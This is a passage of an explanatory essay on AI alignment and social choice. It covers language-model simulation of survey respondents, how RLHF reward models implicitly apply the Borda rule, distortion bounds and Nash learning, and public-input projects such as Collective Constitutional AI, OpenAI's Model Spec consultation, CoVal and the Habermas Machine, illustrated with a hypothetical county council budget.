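The older models would probably have guessed that Nell was less satisfied than she said, because they exaggerated how much poor health reduces satisfaction. If she has merely lowered her expectations, that guess may be closer to the truth than her own cheerful answer, but only by accident, because the models would give the same low guess for a woman with the same records who is perfectly content.

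### Simulated respondents

Language models have done better in studies of other questions. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), Powdthavee and Geiger studied how people in 125 countries perceive each other's support for climate action. Most people support it but underestimate how many others do. The researchers asked four models to predict people's estimates of how many of their compatriots would contribute money, and compared the predictions with a Gallup poll from 2021 and 2022. The best model, a version of Claude, was off by about 5 points on average.

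The models may have done better partly because they were predicting national figures, in which individual peculiarities cancel out. That can't be the whole explanation, since models also got national differences in life satisfaction wrong. It may also be easier for models to learn what people assume about their neighbours, which newspapers discuss all the time, than how content people privately are. Powdthavee and Geiger think that models could replace costly surveys in well-resourced countries, but should only supplement surveys where a population is under-represented. The introduction to *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* describes a similarly mixed record across psychology, political polling and economics.

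*PRISM-X* is an unusually direct test of simulated participants because it compares each one with a real person. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each returning participant's profile, including the participant's own description of their values, and had it repeat the experiment in their place. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four chatbots in the same order as the real participants did. This result is encouraging for a developer who wants to know which chatbot is most popular, but a test with four chatbots can't establish how well the method would rank twenty.

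The simulation was much worse at predicting what a particular person would prefer. It picked her favourite chatbot 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 40% when it was given the conversations she had actually had. People aren't perfectly consistent either, but the favourite implied by a participant's ratings matched the one she ranked first 69% of the time.

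The order of the options also affected the simulated participants far more than the real ones. Simulated participants ranked the chatbot that came first in their instructions as the best 45% of the time, and the one that came last only 7% of the time. Real participants ranked the chatbot in each screen position as the best between 23% and 29% of the time. Shuffling the order stops this bias from favouring one chatbot overall, but it doesn't make the individual answers more accurate.

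When GPT-4o was left to choose its own topics, it tended to discuss remote work or a universal basic income. Only real participants brought up abortion, immigration to Britain and the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The simulated participants also resembled each other much more than real people do, especially in conversations about their emotional wellbeing. This is a serious weakness if they are to stand in for missing people, whose views were sought because they might be different. It also casts doubt on the retraining that Mazeika and colleagues tried, in which a language model played all six members of a citizens' assembly.

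GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have since developed better ways to simulate people. A more accurate simulation would still leave the question of whether people consent to being simulated. A resident who throws away the council's letter may want the council to know nothing about her, and the more accurately a model infers her state of mind from her records, the more it overrides that wish. Participants in *PRISM-X* seemed to care whether people are asked. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of methods that ask people for their preferences at 74, and of methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history at 52.5.

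The council could still use a language model to decide where to send its interviewers. It might ask the model for an estimate for each village, based only on published statistics, and first visit the villages where the estimate differs most from the few replies the council has. A wrong estimate would waste an interviewer's afternoon, whereas the village could lose its clinic if the same mistake were made in the budget formula.

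## What does training on human feedback do with disagreement?

Even if the council's interviewers reached every resident, a developer training a language model on the answers would still have to combine them, because residents want different things from the model. The usual training method does this automatically, using a rule that closely resembles an 18th-century voting system.

### From choices to a reward model

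Suppose the council wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions. Someone asks whether the county should close its smaller village halls, and the chatbot drafts three answers. Answer A argues for closing them, B explains the case for each side, and C does the same less clearly. Annotators see two answers at a time and pick the one they think is better.

The standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), first uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer *y* a score r(y). It assumes that the scores determine people's choices through the *Bradley-Terry formula*:

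P(y chosen over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%. For every recorded choice, the training program computes a penalty,

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is large when the rejected answer has the higher score. It then adjusts the reward model to make the total penalty as small as possible. The reward model is itself a neural network that reads the question and the answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

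Next, the developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores. A second penalty keeps it close to the original model. If this step works perfectly, the chance of each answer becomes proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(s·r(y))

where π₀(y) is the original model's chance of writing that answer and *s* is how strongly the developer lets the scores count.

### The voting rule inside the training

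Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that a reward model ranks answers by the *Borda rule* under ideal conditions, where it has unlimited comparisons to learn from and can give any answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

The proof is short. When the total penalty is as small as possible, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference to it. Differentiating with respect to r(y) therefore gives

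average over z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)] = 0

where P(y beats z) is the share of people who actually prefer *y* to *z*. Each answer's predicted average win rate thus equals its real one, which is its Borda score. Since the predicted rate rises with the answer's own reward, an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

Suppose 55 of 100 annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. If training compares each pair of answers equally often, the results are as follows.

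| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score | Majority contests won | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 2 | 0 |
| Answer B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Answer C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | 0 | −0.99 |

Answer B gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer A to B. The reward model matches every answer's average but gets the pairwise comparisons wrong. It predicts that 63% of people would choose B over A, but only 45% do.

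The next stage of training can widen this modest lead until the chatbot almost always gives B. If the original chatbot gave the three answers equally often, then after training it would give B 55% of the time and A 33% at *s* = 1. At *s* = 5, it would give B 93% of the time and A 7%. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing *preference collapse*.

If the developer keeps only the majority's verdict on each pair, as is common, A beats B and C every time. Training on such data follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, so A comes first. (The theorem requires finite scores, and A's score would grow forever because A never loses. A small penalty on large scores keeps them finite without changing the order.) Discarding minority votes to clean up noisy labels would therefore change which answer the chatbot gives here.

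The Borda rule favours widely acceptable answers such as B, which nobody ranks last, whereas 45 people rank A last. The Copeland rule favours answers that win majorities, however narrow. For a question about village halls, B seems the better choice, because the chatbot serves the people who use the halls as well as those who pay for them. But the Borda rule tends to favour bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate. And if the question were who qualifies for a heating grant, and only A had the rules right, a compromise would have no merit.

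Real reward models can fail in ways that neither rule does. Because a model scores every answer with the same parameters, improving its fit to some comparisons can worsen its fit to others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in a simplified model of this process, the trained scores can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

### Near-duplicate answers

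B beats A under the Borda rule only because C is on the list. Without C, A would lead by 0.55 to 0.45. The Borda rule therefore breaks Arrow's condition that irrelevant alternatives make no difference.

C is also nearly a copy of B, since it makes the same points less clearly and every annotator ranks the two next to each other. B therefore wins because the chatbot also drafted a worse version of the same answer. This matters in practice because a language model's drafts tend to repeat a few ideas in different words.

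Adding a copy of one answer can change which answer leads, even when nobody can tell the copy from the original. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer D to E, 80% prefer E to F, and people are evenly split between D and F. If each answer's score is its average share of support against the others, D leads E by 0.60 to 0.55. If the chatbot then drafts a second version of F that people like exactly as much as the first, E leads D by 0.63 to 0.57.

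One remedy that Halpern and colleagues describe weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other. The two versions of F then share the weight that one had before, and D leads again. But the guarantee assumes that preferences change only gradually as the wording changes. The weighting wouldn't put A back in front of B, because every annotator noticed that C was worse. Someone also has to decide what counts as close, since two sentences that differ only by the word "not" have similar wording but opposite meanings.

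### Why comparisons hide how much people gain

Suppose the council wants to raise residents' average wellbeing. A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much, so a very valuable answer can look ordinary.

Suppose the chatbot has ten possible answers to a question about a reopened hall, one of which gives details of ramps and step-free paths. The 20% of residents who need those details, including Nell, gain 1 point from that answer and nothing from the others. The other 80% gain 0.1 from any of the nine shorter answers and nothing from the detailed one. Average wellbeing is 0.20 with the detailed answer and 0.08 with any of the others.

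Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own gains:

P(person chooses y over z) = σ(β × (gain from y − gain from z))

Gains run from 0 to 1, and β (beta) measures how reliably people pick the answer that is better for them. At β = 5, residents who need the access details choose the detailed answer over a short one 99% of the time, and everyone else chooses the short answer 62% of the time. Overall, the detailed answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons, which is what a developer would also see if nobody cared which answer they got. If 19% of residents needed the details instead of 20%, the detailed answer would lose to every other answer but still produce more than twice as much average wellbeing.

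Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by *distortion*. For each population, they divide the best average wellbeing that a model could have produced by the average that the trained model produces. A training method's distortion is the highest such ratio over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always produces the best possible average, and a distortion of 2 means that it could produce only half of it.

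They prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. Collecting more people's comparisons doesn't help, because the difficulty is in what a single comparison records.

Gölz and colleagues proved that standard training with no limit on how far the model may move from the original has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the expression above. Alipour and Goyal's *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowered the upper bound for the Borda rule to twice that expression when people give full rankings, or about 5.1 at β = 5. The older bound is still lower when β is below about 3.8. The paper also proves the new bound for the Copeland rule, which keeps only the majority's verdict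 on each pair of answers. Ignoring the size of the majority therefore doesn't change this guarantee, though it can change which answer wins.

### Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the best possible guarantee by doing without a reward model. The name refers to John Nash's idea of an equilibrium in a game, not to the Nash product. Two players each choose how often the chatbot will give each answer, and each scores by how often people prefer their answers to the other player's. The goal of training is a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average.

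The proof that this minimises distortion uses one inequality. If *W* is average wellbeing, then

P(y beats z) − 1/2 ≤ β × (L·W(y) − ℓ·W(z))

where L = 1/4 is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. The Nash mix wins at least half the time against whatever would be best for people on average, so L·W(Nash) must be at least ℓ·W(best). The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the lower limit given above. For the Borda rule, Gölz and colleagues had to apply the inequality twice, because it compares each answer with the average alternative instead of with the best one.

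In the village halls case, Nash learning would always give answer A, because A wins every majority contest. That gives 45 of 100 people the answer they like least, so Nash learning's guarantee about the average offers little protection to a minority. If commuters, families and villagers had the circular preferences that make majority voting fail, the chatbot would give each of three answers a third of the time. That is reasonable for suggestions about a day out, but two neighbours who ask whether they qualify for a grant shouldn't get different answers by chance.

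### When the comparisons don't match the model

Gölz and colleagues also found that standard training can do much worse when the language model has to stay close to its original version. Suppose annotators nearly always compare the chatbot's drafts with an expert's answer, which the chatbot could almost never write. The chatbot can write a mediocre answer in English or an answer in Polish. For 97% of residents, the expert's answer is worth 1, the English draft is worth 0.2 and the Polish draft is worth nothing. The other 3% read only Polish, so for them the Polish draft is worth 1 and the other two answers are worth nothing.

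At β = 5, the Polish draft beats the expert's answer in 3.6% of comparisons, and the English draft does so in 3.2%. A reward model trained almost entirely on these comparisons scores the Polish draft higher. The developer then pushes the chatbot to answer everyone in Polish, which produces an average of 0.03, whereas English would have produced 0.19. At β = 10, the best average in a similar example can be about 500 times the one that training produces. Nash learning avoids this because it compares the two drafts with each other, and its guarantee stays the same.

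In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the original model tends to write. They studied a version of standard training that limits extreme rewards. When the two sets of answers match, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning. In a typical case with a mismatch, distortion also grows with the logarithm of how much more often an answer appears in one set than in the other. According to the paper's plain-language summary, standard training doesn't usually break down just because users disagree.

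The two papers are compatible, since the Polish example requires an extreme mismatch. Together they make a good case for having people compare answers from the model the developer is about to train. Borrowing comparisons from an old dataset is cheaper but riskier. All these limits describe the worst possible population, so they can't show how much real users lose.

Rankings of finished chatbots have the same weakness. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and the site ranks the chatbots by fitting a Bradley-Terry formula to these choices. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top-ranked chatbot could be much less useful on average than one further down. The ranking also depends on which chatbots the site pairs most often, and the site pairs new and highly ranked ones more often than others.

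### Asking people more than once

The easiest way to learn how much people care may be to ask each person a second question. If everyone in the access example were indifferent, 25% of people would choose the detailed answer both times in two comparisons with short answers. With the preferences described above, 31% would, because the same people keep choosing it. Halpern and colleagues report that, in some models, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how the different kinds of preference are distributed. A developer could then maximise the average, or use a rule that gives more weight to the worst-off. This only works if the data record which answers came from the same person.

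### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers who can sort annotators into groups can train a reward model for each group and then apply maximin, maximising the reward of whichever group does worst. Suppose everyone in the village halls case gains 1 from their favourite answer, 0.5 from their second choice and nothing from their last. Always giving B produces the highest average, 0.725, but leaves the larger group at 0.5. Giving A a third of the time and B the rest brings both groups to 0.67, so protecting the group that does worst lowers the average to 0.67.

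Maximin also requires knowing which group is worst off, and comparisons can't show that. Adding 1 to every score in a Bradley-Terry reward model leaves all its predictions unchanged, so the choice of zero is arbitrary. It can still decide the answer, because if the developer adds 1 to only the smaller group's scores, the larger group looks worst off under nearly every mix and the rule always gives A. The developer also has to choose the groups, and a group defined by age can hide a badly served minority.

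*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) sets an explicit zero point for each person's gains, which is what that person would get if the system decided between the options by tossing a coin. Its method maximises total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose, and maximin is a special case. A council could, for example, require that no group do worse than under the coin toss. The method assumes that the developer already knows each person's preferences and that a weighted sum of known features can describe them. It still adds up different people's gains, so their units have to be comparable.

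When strength of preference counts, people have a reason to exaggerate it. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that picking one person at random and following their preferences removes this incentive. But Alipour and Goyal prove that the distortion of such a rule can grow in proportion to the number of possible answers. If each person's favourite is useless to everyone else, the rule will pick one of those favourites over an answer that everybody likes almost as much as their own. Protecting the result from exaggeration can therefore greatly reduce people's welfare.

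### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and blends the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to. Each time a person compares answers, the method updates the mix for every group that person belongs to. They prove that with enough data, the method gives every listed group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the method is allowed to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

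The researchers tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into a single comparison for training and measured the results on ratings from people left out of training. They looked at six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 people and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the average distortion for whichever group did worst.

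| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A distortion of 1.28 means that the worst-served group got about 78% of the satisfaction its best single mix would have given it. Training with groups raised that share to about 93%. Choosing coffees at random served the worst-served group better than Nash learning did, because methods that trained one mix for everybody raised average satisfaction at the expense of several smaller groups.

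The coffee result is reasonably good evidence that knowing someone's group can help, since the ratings came from real people and the improvement over Nash learning was well outside the margin of error. But the test was small. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a separate sample of the ratings, and picked some because their tastes differed from the average. They also didn't test standard reward-model training. The evidence from the sky question is weaker, because all the ratings were generated by one language model.

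The method also requires information about which groups a user belongs to whenever it answers. A farm worker who is afraid to tell the council where he comes from would have to reveal it or accept an answer meant for people in general. The developer also needs roughly ten times as many comparisons overall to get the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up 10%.

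### Presenting or matching a range of views

Some methods preserve disagreement without using information about who holds which view. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the disagreement in the data. Two models are enough for the village halls case. One ranks the answers A, B, C and has 55% of the weight, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has 45%. The chatbot could pick one at random, by weight, for each conversation, so that 55% of users would get A and 45% B. This preserves the variety of opinion in the county, but many users would not get the answer they prefer.

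The chatbot could instead match its answer to what it has learned about the user. This would please more people, at least at first, although the extra benefit was small in the follow-up to PRISM. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalised answers may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. For example, a resident who wants the halls closed might never learn why others use them.

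A third option is to include several views in one answer, or to write a statement that most people can accept. This suits questions about values, such as whether the halls are worth their cost, but works badly for questions of fact. Two of the six answers about the sky were wrong, and a summary that gave them equal space would mislead people. Someone therefore has to decide which disagreements the answer should include.

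With any of these methods, the council still has to choose between budgets. The chatbot can explain plan A to commuters and plan C to villagers, or describe both to everyone, but the county can adopt only one plan, and it will apply to all residents.

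## Can the public define the goal?

The council could ask residents to choose between the plans, but they would be answering a question somebody else wrote, as they do when they rate their lives. When Nell rates her life at 7, she supplies a value for *u* in the social welfare function. When she says in a survey how much a step from 2 to 3 matters compared with a step from 9 to 10, she helps set one number in a formula that economists have already chosen. Neither question lets her say that the formula measures the wrong thing. To help decide what counts as a good outcome, she needs a say in what the council measures and which rules its software follows.

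Letting residents help write the survey can change how the council spends its budget. If the council asks residents to rate their roads, Nell gives hers 3 out of 10 and the system resurfaces it. If she had helped to write the survey, she might have suggested asking whether people can go out to meet others without relying on favours to get there. She would answer no, and the remedy would be a ramp, a level path or a bus.

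### Writing indicators with the people they describe

Alexandrova and Fabian argue that defining a term like "wellbeing" requires a standard of what is good, and that this standard is often controversial. They propose *co-production*, in which researchers, officials and the people a policy affects work out the definition together. They tried it with Turn2us, a British charity that gives grants and advice to people short of money. The charity wanted a definition of "thriving" to guide its work.

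The project began with an online survey in which 1,571 current and former users of the charity ranked five descriptions of thriving, each drawn from a different academic theory. Respondents favoured the ones about states of mind, capabilities and psychological needs such as autonomy. The description economists would recognise, being able to satisfy one's desires, had little appeal. Respondents cared less about good moods than about a sense of purpose and freedom from anxiety.

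A working group then took over, made up of four people who had lived in financial hardship, five of the charity's staff and three academics. The project paid the four £11 an hour, including for reading. Members interviewed each other one to one, and two researchers separately labelled the themes in the 39 interviews. They found similar themes, although only one of them knew the academic theories of wellbeing. The group took its draft to a half-day workshop with ten more people who had been short of money, chosen mainly from groups that the first four didn't represent, such as recent migrants. It revised the draft, published it, and asked the charity's users what they thought.

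The result compares a thriving person to a tree. The roots and soil are what people need before anything else can go well. They include money and health, but also allies, access to the benefits and legal systems, time to think and plan, and freedom from the stigma of unemployment. The trunk and branches are finding out what sort of life suits them. One member, a former sales executive, discovered that he loved painting and acting only after he tried them in a homeless shelter. The leaves are signs that this is going well, such as close relationships, independence and feeling at peace. The members with experience of hardship hardly mentioned pleasure or life satisfaction.

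They also rejected most standard measures. The charity had already tried the life satisfaction question and found that answers barely changed while it was helping someone. One woman said she would have called herself satisfied while living with an abusive husband, a clearer case of lowered expectations than Nell's. Long questionnaires were also unsuitable because people applying for emergency money already have plenty of forms to fill in. The most promising alternative was a single question about whether someone has the time, space and resources to plan for the future. GDP, the HDI and the 0-to-10 scale don't measure this, and the answers would show whether a grant had eased the immediate pressure on someone.

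So far there is a definition and a candidate question, but the researchers have yet to test the question as a measure. It is also hard to tell how many of the charity's users share the definition. Only 17 people answered the final survey. On average, they gave the report about 4 out of 5 for reflecting their own experience, but anyone who studies a report on thriving and answers a survey about it is probably well disposed towards it. The charity works mostly with people from professions and skilled trades. It recruited the group from a list of volunteers, and it sometimes removes people from that list for being domineering. Removing them makes for better meetings, but it could also exclude some of the people who disagree most.

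Even so, the project found things that the standard measures omit, and finding them takes far less evidence than showing how common they are. The IEEE procedure for AI projects would have been less likely to find them because, as Schiff and colleagues explain, it takes its indicators from established research and departs from them as little as possible.

### If every group writes its own measure

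Suppose the farm workers and the villagers each write their own measure of wellbeing, scored out of 100. A clinic near the farms would raise the workers' score from 40 to 50, and a hall would raise the villagers' score from 55 to 70. The hall gives the larger rise, but the two scores come from different lists of questions, so 15 points on one may be worth less than 10 on the other. A council dividing one budget between the two groups needs a common scale, which it seems to lose when each group co-produces its own measure.

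The researchers who worked with Turn2us think this worry is exaggerated. When different communities define wellbeing for themselves, they name many of the same things, including health, income, relationships, autonomy and respect. Standard questions can often measure these, and each group can add a few of its own. Neighbouring groups can then meet to agree on a broader definition. Turn2us planned to do this with charities that deal with debt, housing and addiction.

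This reply works for much of what the council does. The council could use the shared questions to divide money between areas and the local ones to decide how each area spends its share. But a need peculiar to one group attracts no money at the first stage. If only the farm workers are afraid of clinics that ask for papers, that fear will never appear among the shared questions. The council would have to keep part of the budget out of the comparison and spend it on needs the local measures identify. Van der Maden and colleagues add that designers lack methods for connecting small studies of people's experiences to the metrics that large systems use.

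### A charity's algorithm and a public constitution

Some developers have gone beyond indicators and let people outside the company write a system's rules. In an early example, *WeBuildAI* (2019), the computer scientist Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. Somebody has to decide which organisation gets each donation. The researchers recruited a small group of donors, volunteers, recipients and staff, and showed them pairs of possible recipients that differed in, for example, distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food.

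A program used each participant's choices to model how that person would decide. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and keep whichever version they thought represented them better. When a donation comes in, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. The participants discussed how much weight each group should have and gave the charity's staff the most. In a test on past donations, the algorithm would have sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without longer drives. The software gives staff a list of recommended recipients, and they make the final choice.

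It helped that everyone knew what a food donation was. A general-purpose chatbot has no single task like that, so in 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked around 1,000 Americans for general principles it should follow, a method they called *Collective Constitutional AI*. The sample roughly matched the US adult population by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements and can add their own. They added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

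Polis sorts participants into groups who vote alike, and in this case it found two. For each group *g*, the organisers estimated the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

P_g = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

A statement's score is the product of these chances. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. If 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one agree with a statement, 74% of people agree overall, but the statement scores only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A statement that 60% of each group agrees with scores 0.36 and ranks higher. Multiplying protects the small group for the same reason that the Nash product protected the villagers. But it protects only minorities that vote alike often enough for the software to detect them, so it would not protect 50 wheelchair users scattered across both groups.

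The organisers merged similar statements and turned the high-scoring ones into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. They trained a small model on each. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability, and did about as well at language and mathematics. The public constitution left out statements that divided the groups, including one that put the common good above individual liberty and one that did the opposite. This is a serious limit for anyone who wants the public to define societal health, because a budget formula has to specify how to weigh the two.

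Anthropic kept the final say. The two models were experiments, but the company later used a principle about respecting disability rights from the public constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

OpenAI has consulted the public about the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a larger effort that August, which recruited roughly 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could write in their own language.

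Participants ranked answers to invented requests on sensitive subjects without reading the Model Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 requests, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI prompted a language model to write three of the answers from different points of view and took the fourth from GPT-4o. To test whether people agreed with the Spec, the company had GPT-5 Thinking read it and rank the same answers. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

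The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. As OpenAI points out, the model's earlier training included data on human preferences, so it might have ranked the answers much as people did regardless of the Spec. A better test would have the same model rank the answers without the Spec, or with a Spec containing different rules. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be evidence about the model's training but little evidence about OpenAI's rules.

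OpenAI then had to turn rankings into rules. In one approach, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and tested which ones brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, which a model checked against what participants had written. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But nobody asked the participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant.

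OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), it adopted a clarification about political content, rejected a change on political content tailored to particular audiences, and put off a decision about erotica. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes at higher levels of the Spec's order of authority. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults that users can already change.

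*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) continued this work by releasing the reasons behind the rankings. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), and could write and rate their own. The cleaned data contain about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, and many of the criteria conflict. For example, on a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another calls for Islamic context.

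The researchers dealt with this by publishing two versions. The full version keeps the conflicts, and the short one keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other. To test them, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, rank new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals ranked the answer that better met the criteria higher in a little over 60% of comparisons, and the crowd as a whole did so in about 75%. So the criteria describe the average participant better than any particular one, and the short version leans towards what most participants already think. The council could use a list like this to explain to residents why the software ranks one budget above another, which it couldn't do with a reward score alone. However, *CoVal* is a dataset and a way of comparing models, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to following the criteria.

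### The Habermas Machine

Ranking and voting take people's opinions as they are, whereas discussion can change them. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that political decisions get their legitimacy from people reasoning together as equals. Such discussion usually requires small groups and a skilled chair. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested whether a language model they called the Habermas Machine could do part of the chair's job.

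In a group of about five people, each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether the voting age should be 16. One model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select a statement. Members then criticise it in writing, the machine produces revised versions in the same way, and the group votes on the result.

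The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. When 439 participants compared the machine's statement with one by a human mediator, they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average after the process. The researchers found a similar rise in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people, whom a specialist organisation had recruited to reflect the British population.

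A 56% preference is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with a cash incentive to write well, so the experiment doesn't show how the machine compares with a trained mediator. The researchers acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts or keep people on topic, so a misinformed group could agree on something false.

Melanie Garson, an expert on conflict resolution at University College London, raised two other concerns when the study came out. Some minorities may be too small to influence a group's statement, even when the outcome affects them most. And people who communicate only through a machine can't explain their feelings to each other, which is how they come to sympathise with opponents. On the first concern, the revised statements gave critics in the minority more weight than their numbers would suggest. But this helps only minorities who are represented in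 the group, and a group of five will seldom include a farm worker. The second concern seems right to mediators and to people who have attended parish meetings, but the experiment can't address it because the participants never spoke to each other.

A machine that searches for statements people will endorse may also find ones that commit nobody to anything, which would not help a council set a budget. Commuters and villagers could all agree that "the county should invest in both transport and community life" and still disagree about how to divide the money. The process would be more useful if each draft had to include a trade-off, such as how many miles of road the county should leave unrepaired to keep one hall open.

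### Who turns up

The people who take part in these exercises are seldom a fair sample. OpenAI's participants could all read English, and the Turn2us group had volunteered. Organisers of citizens' assemblies reduce the problem by inviting people at random, paying them, and choosing among those who accept so that the panel matches the population in age, income and so on. The panel can still differ from the population in whatever makes people accept, just as weighting couldn't correct for lonely residents who never return a form.

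How much this matters depends on what the panel is for. If its job is to set weights, a skewed panel sets skewed weights. If its job is to notice what the indicators leave out, one person who knows is enough, because the council can then survey everyone else about it. The chance that a random panel of *m* people includes at least one member of a group that makes up a share *p* of the population is

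1 − (1 − p)^m

The farm workers make up about 6% of the county's population during the season. A panel of 12 has a 52% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of 50 has a 95% chance. Reserving a seat guarantees that one is included, as long as a worker dares to take it. A small panel with reserved seats can therefore be better than a large representative survey at finding missing indicators. The council should use the survey to set the weights.

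### Who sets the questions

Even if a panel perfectly represents the public, its sponsor can limit the questions to decisions it doesn't mind giving up. OpenAI chose the requests, used language models to write the answers and supplied the first six criteria for each request. The company acknowledges that its choice of requests shaped what people said. Nobody asked the participants whether the company should release a model or how it should make money.

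Letting people add their own items, as Polis and *CoVal* do, is a partial remedy. What happens to those items then depends on the scoring. In the full version of *CoVal*, each criterion counts in proportion to

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

About 16 people rated each of the company's ready-made criteria, which doubles its weight because the fourth root of 16 is 2. When a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. If both kinds have an average rating of 8, the company's criterion counts for 16 and the participant's for 8. But one enthusiast who gives her own idea a 10 has as much influence as 16 people who give a ready-made criterion an average of 5. It would have been better to show the new criteria to other participants, as Polis does, so that the council or the company would know whether an idea was widely shared.

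Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want the public to have a say much earlier. They go through the steps of developing an AI system and argue that people have a stake in nearly all of them, starting with whether anyone should build the system for its intended purpose. Later steps include deciding what data to collect, who labels it and what the system should optimise. Many residents who couldn't choose between two neural networks would still have a view on whether the county's system should be able to explain its decisions, which depends partly on the choice of network. Bachmann and colleagues observe that a few people currently make most of these choices.

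Asking the public about everything would exhaust people, and only those who enjoy meetings would keep taking part. The council could ask about the two or three steps where values matter most. The first question should be whether to use the software at all, because a resident who thinks elected councillors should divide the budget themselves can't express that by moving a slider between roads and halls.

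### Who can say no

In each of these projects, the organisation that asked for advice could ignore it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose a change and that a range of teams within the company approves the final text. The company says public feedback has led to many changes, but the public can't require or block any. A critic can fairly object that this is only consultation, which makes a company look accountable even when it does what it had already planned.

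OpenAI argues that participants judged one answer at a time and couldn't see risks that appear only at scale. Someone may reasonably like a political message written for people like her without considering what happens when a chatbot writes a different one for every voter in the country. OpenAI gives this as an example of what its internal review weighed. The point is sound, but it is at least as good a reason to tell participants about the risk and ask them again as it is to overrule them.

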